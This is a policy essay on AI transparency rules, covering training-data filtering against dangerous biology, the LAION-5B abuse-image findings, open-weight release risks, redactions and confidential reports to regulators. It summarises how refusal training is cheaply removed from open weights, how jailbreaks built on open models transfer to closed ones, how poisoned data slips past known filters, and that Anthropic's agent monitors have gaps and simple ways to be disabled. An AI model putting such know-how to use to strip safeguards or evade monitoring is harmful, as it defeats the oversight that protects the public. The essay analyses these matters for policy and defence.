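Developers filter their training data to remove spam, illegal images, private information and, increasingly, dangerous technical knowledge. Zingg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which attackers who knew how a filter worked could create poisoned data that passed through it. They consider this especially worrying because filtering is one of the few safeguards that can still work after a developer releases a model's weights.

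The danger of disclosing a data filter's exact rules depends on what the filter is for. Someone planting a backdoor needs to get poisoned data past the filters that look for it, so knowing the rules would help them. Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon has much less reason to slip a dangerous document past a biology filter, because they already have the document and can read it themselves.

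Neither law requires enough detail to be very useful in either case. An attacker might learn from an EU summary that a developer uses keywords and a classifier, but not which keywords or how suspicious a document must look before the classifier rejects it. California's law requires a developer to say only whether it cleaned or modified the data, and why.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) discloses far more about its filters than either law requires. The researchers, mostly from the nonprofit EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, tested whether filtering training data could keep dangerous biological knowledge out of an open-weight model even if someone later tried to add it. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. In the strictest version, they removed every document that an automated keyword check flagged, which was 8.42% of the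 documents in the main stage of training. In less strict versions, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored many of them. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

The team tested the models on public questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. In one test, they gave the model all four possible answers together, and in a harder one, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the others.

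| Test | Unfiltered model | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology, answers shown together | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Weapons-related biology, answers judged separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

Guessing would score about 25%, so on the harder test the filtered model appeared to have almost no useful knowledge. Filtering barely changed its general abilities. The model still lacked most of this knowledge after the researchers trained it on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the other safeguards they tested could withstand.

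A filtered model could still answer a question if the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer, and none of their defences held up against such passages combined with retraining. The models were also much weaker than leading ones, and multiple-choice questions only roughly measure whether a model could help someone cause harm.

### Records of what developers removed

O'Brien and colleagues released their models and the code for their filters but, with good reason, withheld the documents that the filters had removed. They suggest that a lack of high-quality data may hinder someone trying to restore the missing knowledge more than a lack of computing power. Another team had spent more than $200,000 creating the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity datasets and tests that the study drew on. Releasing the removed documents might save an attacker some of that work.

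Withholding the collection gave only partial protection because the original web text and the filter were both public. For this reason, some biologists want tiered access to the most dangerous data itself. But the team lost little by keeping the collection private, since other researchers can study the effects of filtering by comparing the released models.

A list of removed documents becomes more dangerous as filters become more accurate. The strictest filter removed 8.42% of documents, while the most selective version, which used a classifier, removed 0.94%. If that classifier was right, about eight in nine of the documents that the strictest filter removed were harmless. Anyone using the longer list to find dangerous material would have to search through a lot of ordinary biology, whereas a perfect filter's list would contain only harmful documents.

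Neither the EU nor California requires developers to publish such a list, but developers could safely disclose more than they do. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful material, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. A company could publish the percentage of documents it removed and the model's scores with and without filtering, as the study did. Readers could then judge whether the filter made a difference, and attackers still wouldn't know where to find the removed documents.

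### LAION-5B and fully open data

Some developers publish the training data itself. Zingg and colleagues note that outsiders can then search for leaked test questions, which a summary would never reveal. But attackers can look for gaps in a model's safety training, and anyone whose work or personal information appears in the data has clear evidence for a lawsuit. Legal uncertainty has already led developers to publish less data.

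LAION-5B, a dataset released in 2022 by the German nonprofit LAION, is an unusually clear example of both the benefits and the dangers of open data. It contained about 5.85 billion links to web images, with captions, but not the images themselves. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that he suspected 3,226 entries of linking to child sexual abuse images. Outside specialists confirmed about 1,000 of them.

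Thiel could search for the images because LAION had published the dataset. If a company had collected the same links privately, outsiders couldn't have checked them, and the company might never have looked. But everyone who had downloaded LAION-5B also had links to illegal images, mixed in with billions of others. LAION withdrew the dataset when the findings became public, but it couldn't recall the copies, and nobody knows whether anyone used them to find abuse images.

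In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. It removed 2,236 suspect links, many of which probably no longer worked, using lists of known links and image fingerprints from child protection organisations. Publishing a cleaned dataset creates a further risk, because someone could compare it with an old copy to find the removed links. But Re-LAION-5B had roughly 300 million fewer links than the old version, so the suspect ones made up fewer than one in 100,000 of the differences.

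Under the EU's current rules, a developer that relied heavily on LAION-5B would have to name it in its training data summary. After Thiel's report, regulators and child protection groups could have used these summaries to see which models to ask about. The developer would also normally have to link to the dataset, so a summary could direct readers to illegal material that nobody had noticed when the developer wrote the summary. That adds little risk if the dataset is already easy to find, and the developer can replace the link once a cleaned version exists.

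A summary is much less helpful when a developer has collected the images itself. The public would see a list of domains and a general description of how the developer removed illegal content, but couldn't tell whether the removal had worked. A child protection organisation could check this privately by comparing its fingerprints with the developer's images, but neither law requires developers to allow it.

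## Publishing model weights for outside scrutiny

People who can't see a company's training data can still test what its model learned, and they can test it much more thoroughly if the company publishes the weights. But anyone can download published weights, and the company can't take them back.

### What researchers and attackers can do with weights

An ordinary user of a hosted model has black-box access, which means they can send prompts and read the answers. A researcher with the weights has white-box access, and can also examine the model's internal activity, scan the weights for signs of a backdoor and retrain the model. Retraining is especially useful for safety testing. When a hosted model refuses a question about a pathogen, an outsider can't tell whether the model could have answered, but a researcher with the weights can train the refusals away and ask again.

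Researchers who download a model also know exactly which model they are testing. Zingg and colleagues point out that a company could serve a different model from the one it advertised, or change the model later. Two laboratories can compare digital fingerprints of their files to confirm that they have the same weights, then repeat each other's tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to weights.

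Weights are less useful for checking training data. Zingg and colleagues report that methods for guessing whether a model trained on a particular text are generally weak, and only slightly better on open-weight models than on closed ones. An illustrator who wants to know whether a model trained on a particular drawing would still need the developer's records.

An attacker can also train the model to stop refusing requests and keep the altered version. A downloaded copy runs without the developer's safety classifiers and identity checks, and the developer can't see what the user asks or close their account. Licences offer little protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

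### Incentives to publish

No major law requires developers to publish model weights. Özcan and colleagues surveyed rules in the European Union, the United States, Britain and China and described no such requirement. The pressure to publish them comes partly from people who want to audit models. Thinking Machines, an American company that released the open-weight model Inkling in 2026, argued that year in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that every model carries its makers' assumptions and biases, and that publishing the weights lets other people inspect and change them.

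The EU AI Act adds a legal incentive, because it exempts many open-source models from its technical documentation rules. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use. The developer must still publish a training data summary and have a copyright policy. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk.

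Some strong models fall below the threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations. It scores the model's capability at 148, compared with 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5. By a rougher estimate, GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computing to train. A model almost as capable as GPT-5 could therefore qualify for the exemption unless the Commission intervened. Such a model would also fall far below the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws.

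An auditor could therefore have a model's weights but less documentation than the law requires for a closed model. Zingg and colleagues worry that lighter duties will lead to less scrutiny of open models. Similarly, the White House's voluntary programme for reviewing advanced models' cyber risks doesn't yet cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

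### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Developers of other open-weight models had reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but an attacker can alter that version. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker with technical experts and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch.

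The researchers first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. They then tried to make it as good as possible at biology, giving it a web browser and specialised training data. They trained another version on 264 hacking puzzles from security competitions.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained model scored one point above the company's closed model o3 on one and below it on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that also had a browser. The extra training barely improved its hacking ability, and every version scored below o3. None of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures came from general problems such as poor time management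 and giving up too early.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained gpt-oss was also below High in biology and cybersecurity. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the retrained model's level. OpenAI released gpt-oss but kept the retrained versions private.

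These tests gave much better evidence about misuse than a refusal rate would have. They probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to existing risks, because OpenAI didn't give its competitors' models the same extra training. But they may have understated the worst case, because the researchers used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and didn't try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

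A stronger reason for caution is that a worst-case test done before release can miss abilities that someone adds later with better training methods. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and then trained the same base model further to produce GLM-5.3. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement to this later training, which more than doubled the model's scores on tests of exploiting software flaws. The company wrote that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". Few attackers could match Z.ai's expertise, but another well-equipped group could have started from the same public weights.

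### How well safeguards survive alteration

Refusal training is easy to undo. In September 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of GLM-5.3, and Vonk reports in *Open weights, no brakes* (2026) that removing the model's safeguards cost about $1,200. Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits when open ones look dangerous, but OpenAI reached a similar result with its own model. Some open-weight models can be misused without much alteration. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyber exploits.

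Users can also damage safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which retraining a model for harmless purposes weakened its safeguards, and standard tests often failed to detect the change. A hospital that adapts an open-weight model would need to repeat the safety tests on its own version.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start can give longer-lasting protection, as *Deep Ignorance* showed, but removing only some of the relevant training data may achieve little. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on about half as much data from several biology datasets as it had used for its closed model o4-mini. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as its general ability would predict. The two results are compatible because the strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* was more thorough.

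### Attacks that carry over to closed models

Publishing one model's weights can also make other companies' models less safe, because attackers can develop a jailbreak on an open model and then use it against a closed one. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues developed jailbreaks using the weights of small open models, then tried them on hosted models that they could only query. The jailbreaks worked on more than 80% of harmful requests to GPT-3.5, roughly half of those to GPT-4 and about 2% of those to Claude 2.

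All three closed models are now obsolete, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. The wide range shows that attacks don't always carry over. Zingg and colleagues report that attacks have sometimes worked even on unrelated models, but they don't give rates for today's systems. Many hosted models also have separate safety classifiers, which an attacker with only an open model's weights can't inspect.

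It is also unclear how much one more release helps attackers. By mid-2025 the model-sharing site Hugging Face already hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models, according to Özcan and colleagues. The new release most useful to attackers would probably be a close relative of a popular closed model, since the two might share weaknesses. Developers of closed models also benefit from research on open models.

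### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The risk of releasing a model's weights depends heavily on how its abilities compare with those of existing models. AISI gave models 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each, and longer simulated attacks on company networks. It then checked when closed models had reached the same level as open-weight ones. CAISI also matched GLM-5.2 with older closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports separate estimates for overall ability and cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public tests with those on tests whose questions are private.

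| Source | What it measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cybersecurity tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2; 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| AISI, July 2026 | A simulated network attack | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| CAISI, 2026 | Overall ability | About 6 months for GLM-5.2 |
| CAISI, 2026 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months on average |
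| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months for GLM-5.3 |
| *How far behind are open models* | 9 public and 8 private tests | 4–6 months on public tests; 8–10 on private ones |

The larger gap on private tests suggests that public scores may overstate open models' abilities, perhaps because developers trained the models on questions similar to those in the public tests. The trend in the gap is also uncertain. AISI found that the cybersecurity gap had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate of the overall gap grew slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

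A model can also gain a new capability before it can use it reliably. AISI's simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 stalled partway through. Another open-weight model, Kimi K3, later finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models finished it in six or seven, according to NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI. The simulated network had no active defenders, so these results overstate what the models could do against a well-protected company.

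Anthropic's analysis suggests a smaller gap for GLM-5.3 than Epoch AI's 6–7 months. Anthropic compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which in April it had judged too dangerous for public release. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights nearly five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. As Vonk recounts, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be chance. On a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%. Two tests can't establish that the models are equal overall, but these cover abilities that a criminal would want.

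AISI treats the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Four to seven months is long enough to repair many software flaws (PHP's developers needed ten weeks for a very large fix), but shorter than the eleven months the first COVID-19 vaccines took. The time helps only if defenders have access to the closed models and use them. Many users also never install the patches they need, and in October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

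### The cases for and against release

The argument for publication most closely tied to auditing is that it allows independent research. Anyone with suitable computers can study published weights without the developer's permission, and can publish embarrassing results without breaking an access agreement. Opponents reply that a company could give vetted auditors white-box access without publishing the weights. That would meet many of the same needs, but the company might choose friendly auditors or turn away a persistent critic.

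Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change told MIT Technology Review that the clearest reason for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026). The suspension of Claude Fable 5 supports her argument. One government's order cut off every user of a hosted model within hours, but it could not have cut off people running their own copies. Zingg and colleagues reply that weights alone don't make a country or company independent, because it still needs computers to run the model and will depend on other developers for a better model when that one becomes outdated.

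Developers also argue that a release adds little risk when similar models are already public. Thinking Machines used this reasoning for Inkling. The company ran its own tests, brought in four outside organisations and retrained the model to look for its worst-case abilities. It concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. Considering marginal risk was reasonable here, but it can't justify releasing the first open-weight model to reach a new level of danger. Repeated small increases in risk can also add up, which is why Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider a model's absolute risk.

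The strongest argument against release is that developers can't correct a mistake afterward, as they can with a hosted model. AISI calls the misuse risk from releasing the weights of a dangerous model "persistent and irreversible". Nobody can monitor private copies either, so developers and officials may not learn about misuse until it causes harm. Özcan and colleagues therefore caution against treating the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety.

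Supporters of release reply that defenders get the models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted by The Next Web calls this overstated, because a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's argument is strongest for organisations with skilled security staff and weak for biological threats, because access to the same model doesn't provide a city with a vaccine.

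A model may also become less dangerous as defences improve. A hacking model from 2026 will find fewer easy targets if developers have used newer models to fix vulnerabilities in their software. This is a reason to delay a risky release, since waiting may reduce the harm without permanently giving up the research benefits.

Withholding one company's weights may achieve little if another company publishes similar ones. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and wants the United States to make safer ones a national priority. A safer American model could give businesses and researchers a better choice, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from choosing a Chinese model or removing the American model's refusals.

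### Staged release and weaker versions

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-known attempt at a compromise. The company published the smallest version, with 124 million weights, in February, then two larger versions in May and August. It released the full version, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, after reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave researchers nine months to study weaker versions and work on detecting machine-written text. But the approach depended on nobody else releasing an equivalent model first, and master's students published their own full-sized version in August.

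Özcan and colleagues propose a more formal version of staged release, in which a developer's tests determine who gets access:

- For most models, anyone could continue to download the weights.
- If a model crosses a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, under security rules like those that protect medical data.
- Other researchers could experiment in a "sandbox", a controlled environment that lets them use a model without copying its weights.
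- If no arrangement is safe enough, the developer would not release the model at all.

Restricted downloads are the weakest part of this plan. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted them publicly about a week later. One leak makes a restricted release an open one, so a model that would be dangerous in public needs a sandbox or similar protection, even if this rules out some experiments.

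Releasing a weaker version avoids that problem, because the developer never hands over the most dangerous model. Özcan and colleagues discuss a related policy in which governments encourage open release up to a capability threshold and protect the models above it. Researchers could use the weaker models to develop methods for finding backdoors or testing safeguards, but not to verify the safety of the stronger product that customers use, because it may have abilities and faults that the weaker model lacks.

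Thinking Machines suggests that a developer start by offering monitored access to a hosted model, letting customers retrain it on the developer's servers, and giving vetted defenders access. The developer would publish the weights only if the evidence from these stages supported it. A developer can reverse any of these stages but cannot recall published weights; OpenAI could not recall even the smallest GPT-2 after publishing it.

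Z.ai used a short staged release for GLM-5.3. Axios's *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company announced a two-week delay in releasing the weights because of the model's hacking ability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says that Z.ai spent that time evaluating the model with vetted security partners and then published the weights under a permissive licence. Two weeks may have been enough to find some urgent flaws, but the PHP fix took five times as long, and many software projects would need more than two weeks to repair flaws and get the patches to users.

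## Redactions and confidential reports to regulators

A developer that thinks one paragraph of a safety report may be dangerous to publish can withhold it, publish the rest, and release the paragraph later if the danger passes. Lawmakers in California, New York and Illinois, and the drafters of the EU's code of practice, gave companies this option. They also ask for some reports that only officials may read. How well this works depends on who can check what a company has withheld, and on how securely officials store what they receive.

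### What companies may withhold

California law lets a developer redact a published safety framework or transparency report where this is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. The developer must describe the character of the redaction and justify it in the public version, and must keep the full text for five years. But it has to explain only as much as the concern behind the redaction allows, so it can say very little if an explanation would itself reveal the danger.

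Some reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services in confidence. The state's public records law exempts incident reports, summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models, and whistleblowers' reports. The office must limit access to the internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know. However, SB 53 doesn't require a company to send the state the passages it has cut from its published documents.

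New York's final text, *Senate Bill 8828* (New York State Senate, 2026), has almost the same redaction clause as California's. Its rules on confidential reports are slightly looser. California's officials must "strongly consider" security risks before forwarding an incident report to another part of government, while New York's can decide whether to consider them. The New York office that runs the law may also write new reporting rules, and the bill suggests that the office could require companies to submit their frameworks.

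An earlier version of the New York act would have required developers to make their unredacted safety protocols available to the state's homeland security division and attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This would have let the state check redactions directly, but the final text has no such clause.

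The Illinois act uses the same redaction clause, but from 2028 the independent auditors it requires may also read the redacted passages. The state receives only an edited copy of the auditor's report, and a company may still redact the report when officials ask to see it. The act exempts unredacted audit reports that the state holds from public records requests, even though it never requires a company to provide one.

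The EU's approach is almost the reverse. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, companies that sign the safety chapter give the AI Office their full safety framework within five business days of approving it. They also give the office a full report on each model by its release, though the office can allow 15 more business days if the company is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report. Companies can redact the model report only where national security laws require it.

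That report contains far more than an American state would receive. It covers the limitations of the model's safeguards, the company's security measures, and an outline of its plans for the next six months. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. For a biology test, these samples could be the questions and answers that companies keep out of their system cards.

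In the public summary, companies may leave out anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. Unlike the state laws, the code doesn't require them to mark what they removed or give a reason.

### One passage under four sets of rules

Anthropic uses AI models to monitor what its AI agents do, and its researchers review about 50 suspicious cases a week. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, Anthropic admits in the public version of the report that the monitoring doesn't reach all use of agents and that there are simple ways to disable it. Anthropic gives the details of those weaknesses only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search engines and training data.

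The second reason is unusual because Anthropic was worried partly about a future AI model reading the information. A model trained on a description of the gaps might learn how to avoid the monitoring. A human attacker would need access to Anthropic's systems to use the same information.

Anthropic wrote the risk report under its own safety policy. Suppose a company put the same passage in a document that each set of rules covers.

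| Rules | What the public reads | What officials receive | Outsiders who can see the full passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | That gaps exist, with a note that the company withheld details for security | The public version, plus a summary of internal-use risks that may omit the details | None by right |
| New York | The same | The same, unless the office adds a new requirement | None by right |
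| Illinois, from 2028 | The same | The public version, an internal-use summary and the edited audit report | The independent auditor |
| EU code | A general summary, possibly with no sign of the omission | The full passage | The AI Office |

EU officials could read details that California officials could not, even though Anthropic is based in San Francisco. The exception for national security laws could narrow that difference, because a company would have to remove the passage from the EU's copy too if American law prohibited sharing it abroad.

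### Who checks a redaction

Under the California and New York laws, nobody routinely checks companies' redactions. Each company decides what it needs to withhold and writes its own justification. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, criticised this gap when the state laws were still drafts. None of the four bills he examined, including one in Michigan, had a process for verifying or contesting a redaction, and the three states that went on to pass laws didn't add one.

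Redactions face some indirect checks. A company that gives a false reason for a redaction may violate the ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith. In California and Illinois, employees who assess or manage these risks can report suspected violations to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. Someone who helped write a report is well placed to notice that a "security" redaction covers an embarrassing test result. New York's act has no equivalent whistleblower section.

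The rule that companies keep the full text for five years could help an investigator, but only if the stored text is the original. A company could easily prove this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the full document alongside the redacted one, as Anthropic did with its reports on unpatched software flaws. An official who later obtained the full document could then confirm that nobody had altered it. The state laws don't require companies to publish a hash.

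Illinois will have the most direct check on redactions. The auditor must assess compliance with the section of the act that contains the redaction clause, so the audit should cover whether redactions were necessary. Hattingh doubted that a private auditor chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle a dispute over a trade secret. An auditor may find it easier to spot a plainly unjustified redaction than to decide a close case.

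### Trade secrets and security reasons

Almost any valuable information that a company keeps confidential can qualify as a trade secret. Hattingh's examples include a model's architecture, its training data, research ideas and knowledge of what doesn't work. A company may therefore use an arguable trade secret claim to withhold something for a different reason. Even a valid claim can leave the public unable to judge a risk. If a company invents a safety test that competitors could copy once they knew its basic idea, it could redact the whole procedure and still comply.

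Hattingh proposes that trade secrecy alone should no longer justify withholding information that the public reasonably needs to understand a catastrophic risk. Developers would also submit their redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge them after giving the developer a chance to respond or suggest another way to disclose the information. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals and some states' fracking rules already require companies to justify their secrecy claims.

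This critique is about trade secrets, but companies could also cite security to hide a commercial motive. They currently have little legal need to, because trade secrecy is already an accepted ground. The temptation is more about reputation, since protecting the public sounds better than keeping information from competitors. A security claim may also let a company give a vaguer explanation.

Hattingh's public-interest exception would make this temptation stronger, because it would restrict trade secret claims but not security claims. A company whose trade secret claim failed would have a reason to claim a security risk instead. The exception would therefore work much better if officials could check every kind of redaction, with advice from someone who understood the security risk.

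States may find it harder to tighten these rules later. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and courts treat trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not publish pesticide data that Monsanto had supplied under a promise of secrecy, but could publish data submitted after the law had changed. In 2002 an appeals court protected cigarette ingredients even without an explicit promise. Hattingh worries that if states never qualify their protection of AI companies' secrets, companies will be able to argue that they reasonably expected it to last. A state could reduce that risk by saying now that the protection has limits.

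### Anthropic's redacted risk reports

The best evidence about how companies use redactions comes from outside reviewers who have read the full text. The evaluator METR (2025) received both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by its own models, and judged the redactions justified on balance. METR also read the full version of a later report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved some parts.

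Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 covered more kinds of catastrophic risk. Its table of contents lists one item as "[Appendix redacted]", next to an appendix on protecting model weights. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew partly on evidence from an earlier METR review. That evidence included answers to more than two dozen questions about the report reviewed then, and a copy of that report containing five passages withheld from the public. METR tried to say where private evidence had influenced its conclusions.

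In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use AI agents internally, METR states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement lets readers know whether the omissions matter without revealing what they were. It is most convincing when the reviewer, not the company, writes it.

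These reviews suggest that Anthropic mostly used redactions for good reasons. But METR could judge only the material it received. The companies also took part voluntarily, so a company with more to hide might not invite a reviewer.

Anthropic's August report had no outside review. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, that version of the company's safety policy requires outside review only when a model is "highly capable", a very high bar, and Anthropic deems the report "significantly redacted". The company therefore decides whether it has redacted enough to need a reviewer. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its board, the power to request a review and approve the reviewers. The trust didn't use that power for the August report, and Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks it should at least do so next time.

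According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic instead asked its own model, Claude Mythos 5, whether the draft assessment misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The company gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code. After 24 minutes, the model wrote that the assessment was largely faithful, but it criticised the complete redaction of one incident. It wrote that the incident was among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models behave as intended, and that the company could have published a more abstract account.

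Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair, but didn't restore the incident. The exchange is useful because readers now know that something potentially important is missing. It can't replace an outside review, since Anthropic built the reviewer, chose what it could see and decided what to publish. Nobody outside the company can tell whether an abstract version would have been safe.

The same report describes a failure in detail. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched these with a model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of those came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

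Anthropic admitted that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors. Publishing that in February would have shown attackers a way in, but Anthropic had not yet considered its contractors' platforms as a source of risk. By August the company had fixed the problem, so other developers could learn from the account and attackers could do little with it. A redaction would have been sensible in February, but hard to justify if it were permanent. Yet none of the three state laws makes a redaction expire when the company fixes the underlying problem.

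The failure also shows a limit of mandatory incident reports. Under the state laws, a safeguard being off for eleven months does not count as a "critical safety incident" unless it leads to serious harm or meets another narrow test. Elected officials also may not know what companies have reported. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar (2026) asked what the company had told government bodies, affected parties and the public about security incidents involving its models. California's anonymised annual summaries won't fully answer such questions.

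### Regulators as targets

A regulator that collects information about companies' weaknesses becomes worth attacking. In January 2024 an intruder broke into a tool that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, used to collect chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken the data, but warned that the intruder may have had access to it. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency disclosed a cyberattack in which hackers accessed confidential documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine. Some of the documents appeared online the next month, and the agency said that someone had altered part of the material, so a leak can also mislead the public.

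The American state filings are less attractive to a thief than the EU's, because they consist mostly of short statements and summaries. The EU AI Office's files may include sample test answers and descriptions of how a company protects its weights.

Incident reports under the EU code are also more detailed. A company must send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes theft of the weights. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A later report must analyse the cause, including the inputs used and how they got past the safeguards. A report on a serious jailbreak could therefore contain a working method. The AI Office needs this information to decide whether other models are at risk, but a leak could spread the attack before the developers of those models were ready to defend against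 it.

Keeping files for less time can reduce the risk of a leak considerably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any organisation holding a document has a 2% chance of leaking it each year. If a company keeps it for ten years, the chance of a leak is about 18%. If a regulator also keeps a copy for ten years, the chance rises to about 33%. If the regulator deletes its copy after one year, the chance is only about 20%.

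The EU has some of the rules it needs for this. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect confidential information and delete it when they no longer need it. The code also asks companies to provide "access" to their reports through a sufficiently secure channel, which seems to let officials read the most sensitive parts without storing them. But the company would then control the only copy. A published hash would help here too, because officials could use it to check that the report hadn't changed since they read it.

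Sharing a report within government creates more copies. California may forward incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Its exemption from public records requests can't bind federal agencies, which would have to rely on exemptions in federal law. New York's act extends its protection to reports that the office sends to other government bodies, but it can't override federal law either. Officials could avoid some of the risk of exposure by forwarding the warning without the technical details. OpenAI proposed a similar approach for software flaws after the PHP case.

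### Reporting dangerous capabilities early

Governments may also need to know about a dangerous ability before a company publishes anything about it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) proposed a system loosely modelled on coordinated disclosure of software flaws. Companies and independent researchers would report new capabilities to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass the important reports to "defenders", mainly agencies responsible for a particular danger, and give them as much time as possible to prepare before the public found out.

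In one hypothetical example, a company discovers before release that its model is unusually good at cyberattacks. The government and AI developers then use the model to protect critical infrastructure. In another, improvements to an open-source biology tool make it much better at designing pathogens, and the government tracks this progress while it develops countermeasures. A short warning would help much less in the second case, because biological defences might take years to develop.

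The proposal depends on people agreeing about what to report. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. To avoid liability, companies might then report too much and overwhelm the coordinator with unimportant warnings. They might also report too little if they feared the law wouldn't protect them.

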